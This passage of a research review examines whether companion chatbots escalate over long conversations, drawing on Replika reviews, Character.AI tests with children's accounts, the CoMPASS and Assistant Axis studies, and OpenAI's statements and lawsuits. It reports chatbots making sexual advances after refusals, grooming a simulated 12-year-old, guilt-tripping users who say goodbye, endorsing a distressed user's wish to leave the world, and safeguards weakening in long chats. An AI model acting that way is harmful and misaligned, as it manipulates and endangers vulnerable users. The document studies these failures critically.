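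## Has escalation over time been recorded in companion apps themselves?

The 19 people whose logs showed delusional spirals mostly talked to ChatGPT. Records from dedicated companion apps contain many examples of sexual pressure, clinginess and threats, but few preserve the order of events. Without that order, we can't distinguish a companion that grew possessive over 200 messages from one that was possessive from its second reply.

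### Advances that continued after a refusal

In *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) searched 154,315 Google Play reviews from 2017 to 2023 for complaints about Replika. After they discarded very short and very long reviews, 35,105 of those left were negative. They used GPT-3.5 to pick out 1,040 that seemed to describe sexual harassment, and human annotators confirmed 800.

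Of these, 177 (22.1%) described persistent misbehaviour. One reviewer said Replika had tried to have sex with them after they had refused several times. Others had downvoted its replies or told it to stop, without success. One had set the relationship to "brother" to prevent flirting, but it still flirted.

Advances after a refusal are at the high end of the intimacy scale, but these reviews don't necessarily describe escalation. The companion may have made the same advances at the same rate throughout.

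The persistence could come from self-conditioning, since the earlier advances are still in the context, or from forgetting. One reviewer had told Replika that they had a boyfriend and only wanted a friend, yet it tried to talk dirty on the second day. If the app had dropped the reviewer's remark from the context, the model had no record of the refusal when it generated the advance.

Another 79 reviews (9.9%) complained about sexual behaviour early in the conversation. One user's companion offered blurred lingerie pictures at the seventh message, saying it had "missed" the user. In 93 reviews, romantic or sexual talk led to an offer of a paid subscription. The app may be designed to make such offers, in which case the previous messages had little to do with them.

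The larger number of persistent cases doesn't mean that trouble usually starts late, because one review could count in both groups and 317 reviews gave too little detail to classify. The researchers also discarded reviews of more than 68 tokens, which were the most likely to tell a story from beginning to end.

Changes to the app also complicate the evidence. Harassment complaints peaked at about 3% of a month's reviews, apparently in December 2022, when Replika introduced erotic selfies for male avatars. (The paper gives December 2023 in one place, but its reviews end in October of that year.) Complaints fell after the company restricted erotic role-play. In *I tell him everything that I do*, Henriksen, Asadi and colleagues analysed 111 Reddit posts by Replika users, some of whom felt betrayed when an update changed their companion. Someone whose companion turns sexual in its third month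 may therefore be seeing the effect of an update rather than of a long conversation.

Training on user feedback can also change a companion for all users at once. Replika's chief executive said that by August 2021 the app was using a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on such feedback.

### Tests with children's accounts

ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* describes tests of Character.AI that the organisation ran with Heat Initiative in 2025. Both groups campaign on children's safety online and want Character.AI limited to adults, so they had a reason to look for harm.

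Adult testers used accounts registered to children and posed as five fictional children aged 12 to 15. They talked to 50 popular chatbots for 15 minutes each and stated the child's age within the first five minutes. They then dropped the chatbots that gave only perfunctory replies and talked to the other 26 for another 30 to 60 minutes at a time.

The report lists 669 harmful replies from about 50 hours, classed as follows: 296 as grooming or sexual exploitation, 173 as emotional manipulation, 98 as violence or harm to self or others, 58 as mental health risks and 44 as racism or hate speech. According to the report, harmful patterns sometimes emerged within minutes, but it gives no counts by position in the chat. It also omits the total number of replies, so we can't calculate a rate.

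The grooming category is also broad, including excessive praise and cuddling as well as simulated sexual acts. Its total therefore doesn't show whether a chat moved from praise to simulated sexual acts or never went beyond praise.

The example conversations are more useful here because they show the order of events, and several escalate. In one, a tester playing a 13-year-old planned to run away with a pirate character and asked how they would get money. The character suggested odd jobs, then picking pockets, then robbing people with blades. It later mentioned finding knives, and when the tester asked whether it would use them on her parents, it said it would use a weapon if it had to.

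In another, a character presented as a 34-year-old art teacher offered a 12-year-old a private lesson, closed the office door, swore her to secrecy and admitted to romantic feelings for her. Later it tried to start a sexual scene, which Character.AI's filter blocked. The tester contributed to the escalation by guessing that the teacher was talking about her, saying she'd had a crush on him since her first class, and offering to change schools so that they could be together. But the chatbot had introduced the secrecy and the closed door before she declared any feelings.

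These examples show that a companion can escalate within a single conversation, but not how often this happens, because the campaigners chose the examples and the testers sometimes raised sensitive subjects to see how a chatbot would respond. A pirate story also tends to become more dangerous as the plot develops, whoever is writing it.

Some of the characters were suggestive from the start. One, called "Enticed Stepsister", was described as so loving that she would glue the user to her ceiling. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) instead tested two widely used partner characters on Character.AI without obviously toxic traits, and still classed 35.7% of their replies as harmful. Characters can therefore give harmful replies without having an extreme description, but an overall rate doesn't show whether later replies were worse than earlier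 ones.

### A lawsuit over months of chats

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, filed in October 2024, the mother of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer alleged that Character.AI's chatbots had drawn her son into an obsessive relationship that led to his suicide. Her complaint quotes his chats, including a final exchange in which a chatbot asked him to come home to it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so her claims were never tested at trial.

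Even if the excerpts in a complaint are all accurate, one side chose them from months of conversation and had no reason to quote the many ordinary messages. Finding out whether the character became more intense would require comparing its last messages with its first ones and with those ordinary messages.

### Manipulation after four replies

Companions can also behave badly after almost no conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with the companion before sending a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." The researchers did this 200 times per app, with a new account or a fresh chat each time so that earlier conversations couldn't affect the result.

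In five of the apps, 37.4% of the companions' answers were emotionally manipulative. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz, with Character.AI at 26.5% and Replika at 31%. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellness, gave no manipulative answers.

Many of these answers were mild, like "You're leaving already?" But about 50 of the 1,000 answers from the five apps were already near the top of the control scale. They suggested that the user couldn't leave without the companion's permission, and some described physical restraint.

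Manipulative behaviour therefore doesn't require a long conversation, and De Freitas and colleagues describe it as the apps' default. But they tested only one conversation length, so we don't know whether the same companions would have been more manipulative after 40 exchanges. In the real conversations they analysed from other chatbots, goodbyes were more common in longer chats, so a user who says goodbye after four exchanges isn't typical.

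### How people answer a clingy companion

The user in the invented exchange apologised when her companion reproached her. De Freitas and colleagues provide some evidence that people respond this way. They had 1,161 adults talk to a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave one of six scripted answers, and participants could leave or continue.

| Scripted answer to the goodbye | Average number of further messages from the participant | Polite responses | Negative responses |
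|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral farewell | 0.23 | – | – |
| It wants to say one more thing | 3.60 | 22.4% | 4.1% |
| It grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 43.5% | 32.6% |
| It demands an answer | 1.46 | 39.1% | 10.9% |
| The user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 55.3% | 6.4% |
| It needs the user and exists only for them | 0.93 | 54.2% | 20.8% |

The percentages come from about 50 sampled conversations per manipulative answer, in all of which the participant wrote again. Three-quarters of these participants repeated that they wanted to leave, but many did so gently. One reassured the companion, "You have been more than enough."

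In that conversation, the companion kept pleading after its scripted line, asking, "Don't I matter to you at all?" This is consistent with carry-over, but it is only one example, and the chatbot's instructions might also explain it.

The experiment could provide much better evidence, because participants were randomly assigned to receive either the needy line or a neutral farewell. Researchers could compare how needy the companion's next replies were in the two groups, though they would have to account for how few people wrote anything after the neutral farewell. De Freitas and colleagues analysed the participants' behaviour but not the companion's later replies, and ethics rules prevent them from sharing the transcripts.

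In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the promise of one more thing was about as effective at keeping participants talking after a 5-minute chat as after a 15-minute one. Companions may not need a long relationship to influence users, at least when they appeal to curiosity. Guilt may work differently, since people could feel guiltier towards a companion they have known for months.

### What ordinary long chats look like

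The study of well-being among Character.AI users by Zhang and colleagues gives a better picture of everyday use than app tests or complaints do, because 237 users donated 4,664 chat sessions. These contained 464,687 messages, or about 100 per session.

Emotional and social support came up in 80.3% of the sessions, romantic or intimate role-play in 68.0%, and risky or dark role-play in 30.7%. The first two figures add up to 148%, so in at least 48% of sessions, the model's context must have included both a user's real troubles and a romance.

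The labels apply to whole sessions, so a chat that was romantic from the greeting counts the same as one that became romantic at message 90. They don't show that the romance grew out of the support or that it was unwelcome.

The average of 100 messages may also be misleading. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed another collection of donated chats, after removing very short ones and role-play unrelated to the user's real life. Half of the 98 Character.AI chats had 32 messages or fewer, and half of the 47 Replika chats had 30 or fewer. A few very long chats raised the Replika average to 564. Escalation that takes hundreds of messages would affect only a small share of conversations, although the people in them may be the most attached to their companions.

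Chu and colleagues sorted the chatbots' replies into types, such as giving advice or agreeing with a belief, and tried to predict which type would come next. They predicted better when they knew the type of the chatbot's previous reply as well as the user's latest message than with the user's message alone. Self-conditioning would produce this pattern, but so would a topic that lasts for several turns, as in the ChatGPT logs.

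The study could measure change over weeks only for GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model that 110 people talked to weekly for four weeks, with memory between sessions. When users expressed inner distress, the estimated chance that it would ask a follow-up question fell by about 8 percentage points per week. The chance that it would set a boundary, push back or refer them to outside help rose by about 4 points. Its replies therefore became more distant over time. But GPT-4.1 had only a minimal system prompt, and a companion told to play a devoted girlfriend might become more intimate instead.

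### The logs that researchers would need

The donated Character.AI and Replika chats don't include the character's settings, so researchers can't tell whether a possessive reply simply follows the character description.

*RealCompanion* (2026) shows that researchers can collect and release records of daily companion use. It contains 27,218 messages from ten people who used a friendship companion on a total of 430 days. The companion wrote first on 217 of those days and the user on 207. Studies that look only at replies would miss these opening messages. But ten people are too few to study rare behaviour such as threats.

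To detect escalation, researchers would need the position and time of every message in a much larger set of companion chats. To explain it, they would also need the rejected versions of each reply, any edits, and the character description and memories the model was given for each reply. App companies must already hold much of this, because their software uses it to generate the next reply. The companies would also have to record which version of the model was running.

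If a companion's first jealous reply came at message 180, researchers could use such a log to check whether the user had rerolled until it appeared, whether a note about jealousy had entered the memory a week earlier, or whether the company had changed the model that morning.

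## What happens in controlled tests as conversations get longer?

In a controlled test, unlike in donated chats, researchers choose the context and record every message in order, so they can follow a model's behaviour from the first turn to the last. The tests below all used general-purpose models, though some played characters.

### A model plays the user

In most such tests, one language model plays the user for a limited number of turns and another model, the judge, scores the chatbot's replies. In *VERA-MH*, Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) used this method to test how chatbots respond to people who may be suicidal. With clinicians' help, they created 100 personas with different levels of risk, and recommend two conversations of at most 30 turns with each. The judge answers up to 35 questions about each conversation, such as whether the chatbot asked about the danger. The judge's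 ratings agreed with clinicians' ratings about as well as clinicians agreed with one another (0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

A simulated user can't be harmed and can have hundreds of conversations, but may not behave much like a person. Early versions of the simulated users in *VERA-MH* wrote several flawless paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely.

The larger problem is that the simulated user's script may cause the escalation. Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026), in *CoMPASS*, told their simulated user to keep escalating even when the chatbot pushed back. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, told theirs not to start anything delusional but to be "willingly led". If a conversation with the first user escalates, the script may be the whole reason. With the second, the chatbot has to lead, but the user may follow it further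 than most people would. Comparing chatbots within each study is more informative than measuring how much any one of them escalates, because they all face a user with the same instructions.

Simulated users can also drift. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, asked simulated clients about their worries and feelings before a conversation and at intervals during it, and found that their answers changed. Some clients began to echo the chatbot. Labelling each earlier message as the client's own or its partner's reduced the drift, and human checkers found no echoing afterwards. Without such a fix, a simulated user could become more intense along with the chatbot, even if a person would have objected.

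### Drift away from the default assistant

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measured drift inside three openly available models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The researchers looked for a pattern in these numbers that separates a chatbot's usual helpful manner from the characters it can play.

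They told each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and asked it the same 240 questions in every role. After discarding answers in which the model hadn't taken on the role, they averaged the activations for each role. They also averaged the activations for the model's normal behaviour. The Assistant Axis is the difference:

Assistant Axis = average for normal behaviour − average across the roles

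Projecting a reply's activations onto this axis gives a number that is high if the reply resembles the default assistant and low if it resembles the other characters. Consultants and analysts are near the assistant end, while hermits, bards and ghosts are far from it.

Lu and colleagues altered the models' activations directly to check that the axis affects behaviour. They told Qwen to be an economist and asked where it came from. Its normal reply was that Alibaba had developed it, but when they pushed its activations away from the assistant end of the axis, its reply was that it had been born in São Paulo. With a stronger push, Llama's and Gemma's replies became mystical and poetic.

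The researchers then ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four domains, without giving the chatbot a character. In coding and writing help, the models drifted slightly but stayed within the assistant's normal range. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, they drifted much further. This happened with all three models and with each of the three models that played the user, so the habits of one simulated user can't explain it. The therapy-like conversations are the most relevant here because people tend to talk about their feelings with companion chatbots.

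Replies far from the model's default assistant persona followed messages in which the user disclosed something painful, pressed the model to reflect on itself, demanded that it describe its inner experience or asked for writing in a particular voice. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the model close to that default.

### The latest message or the earlier replies?

Lu and colleagues also tested how well the meaning of a user's message predicts where the model's next reply will fall on the axis, using about 15,000 messages per model. The messages accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. They conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the user's latest message, and much less on where the model was before.

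This seems to contradict self-conditioning but doesn't rule it out, because the analysis didn't include the model's previous position as a predictor. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the user's message also depends on the model's earlier replies, as the apology did in the invented exchange. Sending the same message after different replies, as in the soup example, would separate the effect of the replies from that of the message.

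The result fits Mehta and colleagues' finding that users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot in delusional chats. It doesn't test their other finding, that the chatbot's own replies had a slower influence.

### When drift leads to harmful replies

A model can be far from the default assistant and still be harmless. In a separate two-turn test, Lu and colleagues first had a model answer an innocent question in one of the 275 roles, then asked it something harmful, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack. Models complied more often if their first reply was further from the assistant end. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful replies.

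The demon role also produced more harmful answers than the angel role, although both were about equally far from the assistant on the axis. This suggests that a tender companion character and a threatening one could look similar on the axis. The test assigned each role in a single step, so it can't show that gradual drift over 15 turns has the same effect.

Lu and colleagues' case studies do follow gradual drift, although they are hand-picked. In one, a simulated user grew attached to Llama, which was cautious at first but later said, "I've never interacted with anyone like you before." When the user spoke of leaving the world behind, Llama endorsed the idea. Its position on the axis fell slowly throughout the conversation.

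The researchers replayed the same user messages with activation capping, which stops the activations from moving too far from the assistant end. This time Llama recognised the signs of serious distress. Since the user's messages hadn't changed, the drift inside the model must have contributed to the harmful reply, at least in this conversation.

### A simulated user who wants a relationship

*CoMPASS* measures whether chatbots encourage parasocial attachment, the kind of one-sided bond people can form with a television presenter. Singh and colleagues tested eight models that were free to the public in April 2026. Four simulated users, including a student and a recently widowed retiree, each opened with an ordinary message, such as a homework question.

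In the control condition, the user stayed neutral. In three others, the user increasingly treated the chatbot as a person, expressed affection for it, or relied on it for decisions and company. A fifth combined all three behaviors. Five repeats of each combination produced 800 conversations of at most 12 turns.

A judge model scored every reply from 0 (keeps a boundary) to 3 (actively encourages the attachment). The table shows each model's average score across all conditions and how its scores changed per turn in the combined condition.

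| Model | Average score | Change per turn: accepting that it is like a person | Change per turn: returning affection | Change per turn: encouraging dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.26 | +0.01 | −0.01 | −0.06 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.39 | +0.03 | +0.04 | +0.04 |
| GPT-5 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.80 | +0.15 | +0.15 | +0.08 |
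| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | +0.34 | +0.31 | +0.16 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.82 | +0.29 | +0.32 | +0.17 |
| Grok, older fast version | 0.99 | +0.22 | +0.23 | +0.10 |

The Gemini and Grok models encouraged the attachment more as the user pressed harder. By turn 10 of one combined conversation, Gemini 3 Flash was telling the widower, "You aren't just a session of data to me." GPT-5's level of encouragement stayed about the same, and the Claude models either stayed the same or became slightly more reserved, so a user who keeps escalating does not always make a model more encouraging.

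The rises are harder to interpret. When a conversation opens with a homework question, the chatbot has no affection to return, so scores almost have to start low. A chatbot that always matched the user's warmth would score higher as the user grew warmer, even if its willingness to set boundaries never changed. To test whether that willingness declines, researchers could send the same declaration of love on turn 1 and on turn 12 and compare the replies.

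The conversations also differed in length because the simulated user could give up after repeated refusals. The user did so in almost every conversation with Claude Haiku outside the control condition, so Haiku's scores for late turns come from the few conversations that were still going.

The size of the differences depends on the judge. Claude Sonnet 4, the main judge, gave 52% of replies a score of 0, while GPT-5.2 gave 9% that score. The highest-scoring model encouraged attachment about seven times as much as the lowest by Claude's scores, but 2.4 times as much by GPT-5.2's. In seven of the 24 comparisons between one kind of pressure and the control condition, the two judges' scores changed in opposite directions.

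Claude Sonnet 4 also played the user, and two of the eight models tested were versions of Claude. But GPT-5.2 ranked the eight in almost the same order, so a bias towards Claude can't easily explain the ranking.

Twelve turns may be too few to see the worst replies. In a single 36-turn trial, the older Grok model eventually called the user "my beloved" and supported the user's choice to live entirely for the model. Singh and colleagues also cite AnthroBench, an earlier five-turn test in which the simulated user didn't escalate. For nine of the 14 human-like behaviours it measured, at least half of the instances first appeared after the opening turn. A reply was also more likely to show human-like behaviour when the previous reply had. As in the donated chats, the model may have been influenced by its own earlier replies, or the topic may just have continued.

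### Testing the app people use

Researchers usually test models through an API, the connection that software developers use, because this lets them automate the tests. Most people talk to ChatGPT through its website or app, where OpenAI may add other instructions and filters. Kirgis and colleagues compared the two by having research assistants paste a simulated user's messages into ChatGPT by hand.

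Researchers ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, 14 with each model (GPT-4o and GPT-5) in each setting. The openings included signs of mania, conspiracy theories and questions about AI consciousness. Two people graded every reply, rating the strength of each instance of a behaviour from 1 to 3. A reply could contain several instances, so the average score per reply can exceed 3.

| Behaviour | GPT-4o, ChatGPT | GPT-4o, API | GPT-5, ChatGPT | GPT-5, API |
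|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing delusions | 3.57 | 6.59 | 1.06 | 1.02 |
| Escalating the story or emotions | 1.73 | 3.01 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Flattery | 1.66 | 1.98 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Pushing back | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Referring the user to help | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.85 | 1.50 |

In ChatGPT, the two models had similar scores for delusions and escalation during the first few turns, but their scores were far apart in the second half of the conversation. A five-turn test would have missed most of the difference.

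GPT-4o and GPT-5 had nearly equal average scores for referring users to help, but GPT-4o's referrals peaked on turn 4 and then declined, while GPT-5's increased until near the end. If a user becomes more deluded as the conversation continues, the later referrals are more useful, but an average over all 20 turns doesn't show when the referrals happened.

GPT-4o initially scored higher for delusions and escalation in the API than in ChatGPT, but after turn 15 there was no measurable difference. ChatGPT's added instructions may have lost their effect over many turns, though the test doesn't identify the cause.

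These results come from only 14 conversations per setting, and the two graders' scores for individual replies correlated only moderately, at 0.41. Results also varied by topic. In ChatGPT, GPT-4o's harmful behaviours outweighed its helpful ones in all five conversations about conspiracies, but the reverse was true in three of the five about mania or psychosis.

Model updates add more uncertainty. In August 2025, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour through the API on the same 14 openings. By October, helpful behaviour was far more common, although the model's name in the API had not changed.

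### Does drift level off?

If every intense reply made the next one more intense, a conversation could escalate without limit. *CoMPASS* can't show whether this happens, because its scale stops at 3. At 0.34 points per turn, a model that started at zero would reach 3 in about nine turns. After that, its score couldn't rise any further, even if its replies kept getting more intense.

*Drift No More?* (2025) reports that drift stabilised in its experiments instead of growing indefinitely. Reminding the model of its goal lowered the level at which drift settled. But the experiments used rewriting tasks and a benchmark of practical, multi-turn tasks, neither of which involved romance.

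Conversations between two copies of the same model are closer to an open-ended chat because there is no task to finish. The best-known example involves Claude Opus 4, a model made by Anthropic. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026), Anthropic reported in 2025 that copies of the model fell into a "spiritual bliss" state in over 90% of their conversations with each other. They moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols and a very small vocabulary.

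The conversations ended in a recognisable state even though no human was there to start the escalation or slow it down. One proposed explanation is feedback, with each copy reflecting its partner's positive tendencies back in a slightly stronger form.

Ko and Geiping looked for such end states in 20-turn debates about 20 controversial topics. They converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning and style, then removed the effect of the topic. When a model debated a copy of itself, its final replies on different topics resembled each other more than they resembled any other model's final replies. This also happened when the copies discussed a topic without having to take sides.

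The end states varied by model. Claude Haiku 4.5 often commented on the conversation itself, Grok 4.1 stayed argumentative, and Nemotron expressed strong agreement. When Ko and Geiping let the copies discuss a topic freely, each model's opinion settled at its own level rather than simply becoming more extreme.

When two different models debated, each usually moved part of the way towards its partner's end state. Claude Haiku moved about 27% of the way on average and GPT-4.1 nano about 67%. Some habits also spread. For example, models tended to flatter their partners more when debating GPT-4o mini or Qwen 3.5.

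These percentages come from language models debating policy with each other, so they don't carry over to users' relationships with companion chatbots. But the experiments show that a feedback loop can settle at a level that depends on the model. That level isn't necessarily safe, since a companion could settle into constant jealousy.

### Characters that fade

Lu and colleagues measured how far an ordinary assistant moves from its default. A companion's character description usually gives the model a different role from the start, such as a vampire or a devoted girlfriend, so drift can mean that the model goes back to acting like an assistant.

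*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models in conversations of more than 100 turns. The models played eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and HAL 9000, the computer from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In one set of conversations, the user asked the character about itself, such as what its favourite book was. In the other, the user made practical requests, such as for a shortbread recipe.

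The researchers prepared all the user messages in advance, so a simulated user couldn't add to the drift by reacting to the replies. They then cut each conversation at ten points and asked the same test questions at every point. This let them measure, for example, Lestat's personality before any conversation, after about a dozen turns, and at later points.

In both kinds of conversation, the characters' knowledge, style and consistency declined, and their answers to a personality questionnaire moved towards those of the same model without a character. Style and consistency declined more when the user asked for practical help. These changes occurred even though the longest conversation fitted within the context window.

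At the start, models playing a character were more likely to answer harmful requests than models without one. As the character faded over the conversation, they refused more of these requests, until they behaved much like the ordinary assistant. In conversations about the character, they also refused more harmless requests, so a companion that fades may become more annoying as well as safer.

These characters weren't romantic partners, and nobody confided in them or rewarded them for intensity. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also measured how well a model stayed in character, not how intense its replies were. A model that slipped out of character might become less affectionate if the character was gentle, or friendlier if it was cold, like HAL.

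Models don't always drift out of character as the text gets longer. *ANIMASK* (2026) had six models play characters in simulated stories. When given an explicit character description, they scored between 87 and 96 out of 100 on average for the character's knowledge, relationships and traits, and their scores typically didn't decline over the story. Without the description, the models had to infer the character from the story so far, and their portrayals drifted further from the character as the text grew. A story may also help models stay in character better than a series of unrelated questions does, because each scene requires them to play the character again.

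The position of the character description in the context may also matter. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) examines AI agents whose character description was still in the conversation but no longer in the system-level instructions, which developers train models to prioritize. It distinguishes having information about a character from speaking as that character. For example, a companion chatbot could retain the description of a girlfriend character but answer like a customer service assistant.

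### Why a companion could soften or escalate

Practical questions can bring a model back to its default even after it has answered unethical requests. In another of Lu and colleagues' case studies, the user told Qwen to play a broker of illegal stock tips, and it answered several such requests. The user then asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby investor should do research. Qwen's activations returned to the assistant's range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the attempts.

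Which way a companion drifts may therefore depend on what the user talks about. If the woman in the invented exchange spends an evening asking for soup recipes, the companion will probably drift towards being a helpful assistant, and its jealousy may fade. If she talks about being lonely and asks whether it really missed her, her messages will be like those that moved Lu and colleagues' models away from the assistant persona.

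The starting point matters too. Take the arithmetic from the rerolling example with a carry-over of 0.8, but replace the boost from rerolling with a constant push of 0.3 per turn from the character description and the user's messages. Zero is now the intensity of a bland assistant, and the numbers are again made up:

next reply = 0.8 × previous reply + 0.3

The intensity approaches 0.3 / (1 − 0.8) = 1.5 whatever its starting value. The table compares a shy companion that starts at 0 with a possessive one whose greeting puts it at 3.

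| Turns since the start | Shy companion | Possessive companion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 1.01 | 1.99 |
| 10 | 1.34 | 1.66 |
| 20 | 1.48 | 1.52 |

Under the same rule, the shy companion escalates and the possessive one softens. If the user's messages raised the push to 0.7, the level would be 3.5 and both would escalate. If she started talking about recipes and the push fell to 0.1, the level would be 0.5 and the possessive companion would lose most of its intensity.

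The character description can have a lasting effect by adding to the push on every turn, as it may have done in *ANIMASK*. The model's training also matters. In *CoMPASS*, the simulated user got the same instructions with each model, but scores rose for Gemini and Grok and stayed flat or fell for Claude. More conversation can make a model worse, as it did when GPT-5.4 read hundreds of extra messages from delusional chats.

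None of these tests let the user reroll a reply, and none carried memories from one session to the next. Rerolls or memory could keep a character from fading, because a user might reroll the bland replies and a stored note could restore the character's jealousy in the next chat.

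## What have developers said about safeguards in long conversations, and why would they weaken?

In February 2023, Microsoft opened a new version of its Bing search engine to early testers, with a chatbot built on an OpenAI model. Within days, some long conversations went badly wrong. In the best-known one, which lasted about two hours, the chatbot told *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

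Microsoft wrote on its Bing blog that very long chats could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes took on the tone of the user's messages. The company then limited each conversation to five turns and each user to 50 turns a day. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, and the software cleared the context.

Clearing the context removes both the user's messages and the model's earlier replies, so even if Microsoft's cap on conversation length worked, it would be unclear which of them had caused the problem. Microsoft began raising the cap the following week.

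### OpenAI's statement of August 2025

Safeguards are the trained refusals, crisis responses, filters and monitors that developers use to prevent harmful replies. In *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken over a long chat. The company wrote that its safeguards "work more reliably in common, short exchanges" and that "as the back-and-forth grows, parts of the model's safety training may degrade".

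As an example, OpenAI said ChatGPT may correctly point someone to a hotline when they first mention suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

Training makes a supportive reply very probable after a message about suicide, but that probability can fall as the context grows. The word "degrade" could mislead here, because the model's parameters stay the same during a conversation and it loses nothing it learned in training.

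As a second safeguard, OpenAI runs classifiers, separate programs that check ChatGPT's replies and block those that violate its safety rules. OpenAI admitted that these sometimes underestimate how serious a message is, but it didn't link that fault to the length of the conversation. It also didn't explain why the model's training has less effect in long chats, how often this happens or after how many messages.

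### *Raine v. OpenAI*

OpenAI published the statement on the day it was sued by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide earlier that year. They sued for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). In a press release, Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), the family's lawyers alleged that ChatGPT had validated and encouraged the boy's plans and helped him carry them out.

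Fortune (2025) reported the allegations in more detail. Raine first used the chatbot for homework and other everyday tasks, then began to talk about his mental health. When he mentioned suicide, the chatbot sometimes offered crisis resources but often didn't. He mentioned suicide 213 times, the chatbot mentioned it 1,275 times, and OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm.

The ratio of six mentions to one doesn't measure encouragement, because a chatbot usually writes more than the user does and a reply urging someone to call a suicide hotline also mentions suicide. The 377 flagged messages are more informative. If that number is right, OpenAI's monitoring recognised danger in individual messages, and the failure was in what happened afterwards. According to Bloomberg Government, the parents also claim that OpenAI blocked users who sought copyrighted material but chose not to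 do the same in conversations about self-harm. That would be a design decision, a different problem from safety training losing its effect.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company argued he had violated its terms of service, which forbid users to ask for advice about suicide. It also said he had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts going back to age 11, and that the complaint quoted his chats selectively. The family's lawyer replied that OpenAI was blaming the boy for using ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to act.

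The chat logs that OpenAI cited are under seal, so outsiders can't check whether the safeguards weakened as the conversation got longer or failed at the same rate throughout. OpenAI's August statement doesn't settle this either, because the company referred to "recent heartbreaking cases" without naming Raine, and its hotline example was hypothetical.

San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (February 2026) grouped the case with 11 others over the objections of Raine's father, and paused them all until a new judge took over. The lawyers who had asked for the grouping alleged that ChatGPT's design made users dependent through features including sycophancy, pressure to keep a conversation going and a persistent memory that "stockpiled intimate personal details".

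The litigation has grown since then. In July there were about two dozen suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). By 1 December there were 33 (The San Francisco Focal, 2026, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*), and the families were still pursuing them in court (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*).

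A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under strict product liability, a company can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, so this rule wouldn't apply.

### Rerouting and the 95% figure

A week after its August statement, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would soon reroute sensitive conversations to a reasoning model if its system detected signs of acute distress, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI's tests had found that reasoning models follow safety rules more consistently. By late October, the company reported that it was rerouting such conversations.

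After rerouting, the new model still reads everything the old one wrote. *DelusionEval* gives some reason to think that switching models can still help, since the GPT-5.4 models usually didn't continue the delusions in chats that other models had written. But rerouting only works if the system detects the danger, and a user whose companion has started complaining about her friends may show no sign of acute distress.

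In the October report, *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI also estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in long conversations. It based the estimate on a set of conversations built from real situations, choosing those in which a model was likely to fail. In long chats where the user asked for instructions for suicide or self-harm, OpenAI found that the October version of GPT-5 was safer and that its safety held up better.

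OpenAI's text gives no comparable percentage for the earlier models and doesn't define reliability. The definition makes a large difference. If 95% of conversations contained no unsafe reply, one conversation in 20 went wrong. If 95% of individual replies were safe and failures occurred independently, a conversation with 20 risky moments would have a 64% chance of at least one failure:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

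These conversations were deliberately difficult, and OpenAI warns that error rates in its tests don't represent everyday use. Failures are probably much rarer in everyday use, but the test doesn't show how much rarer.

### Safety summaries

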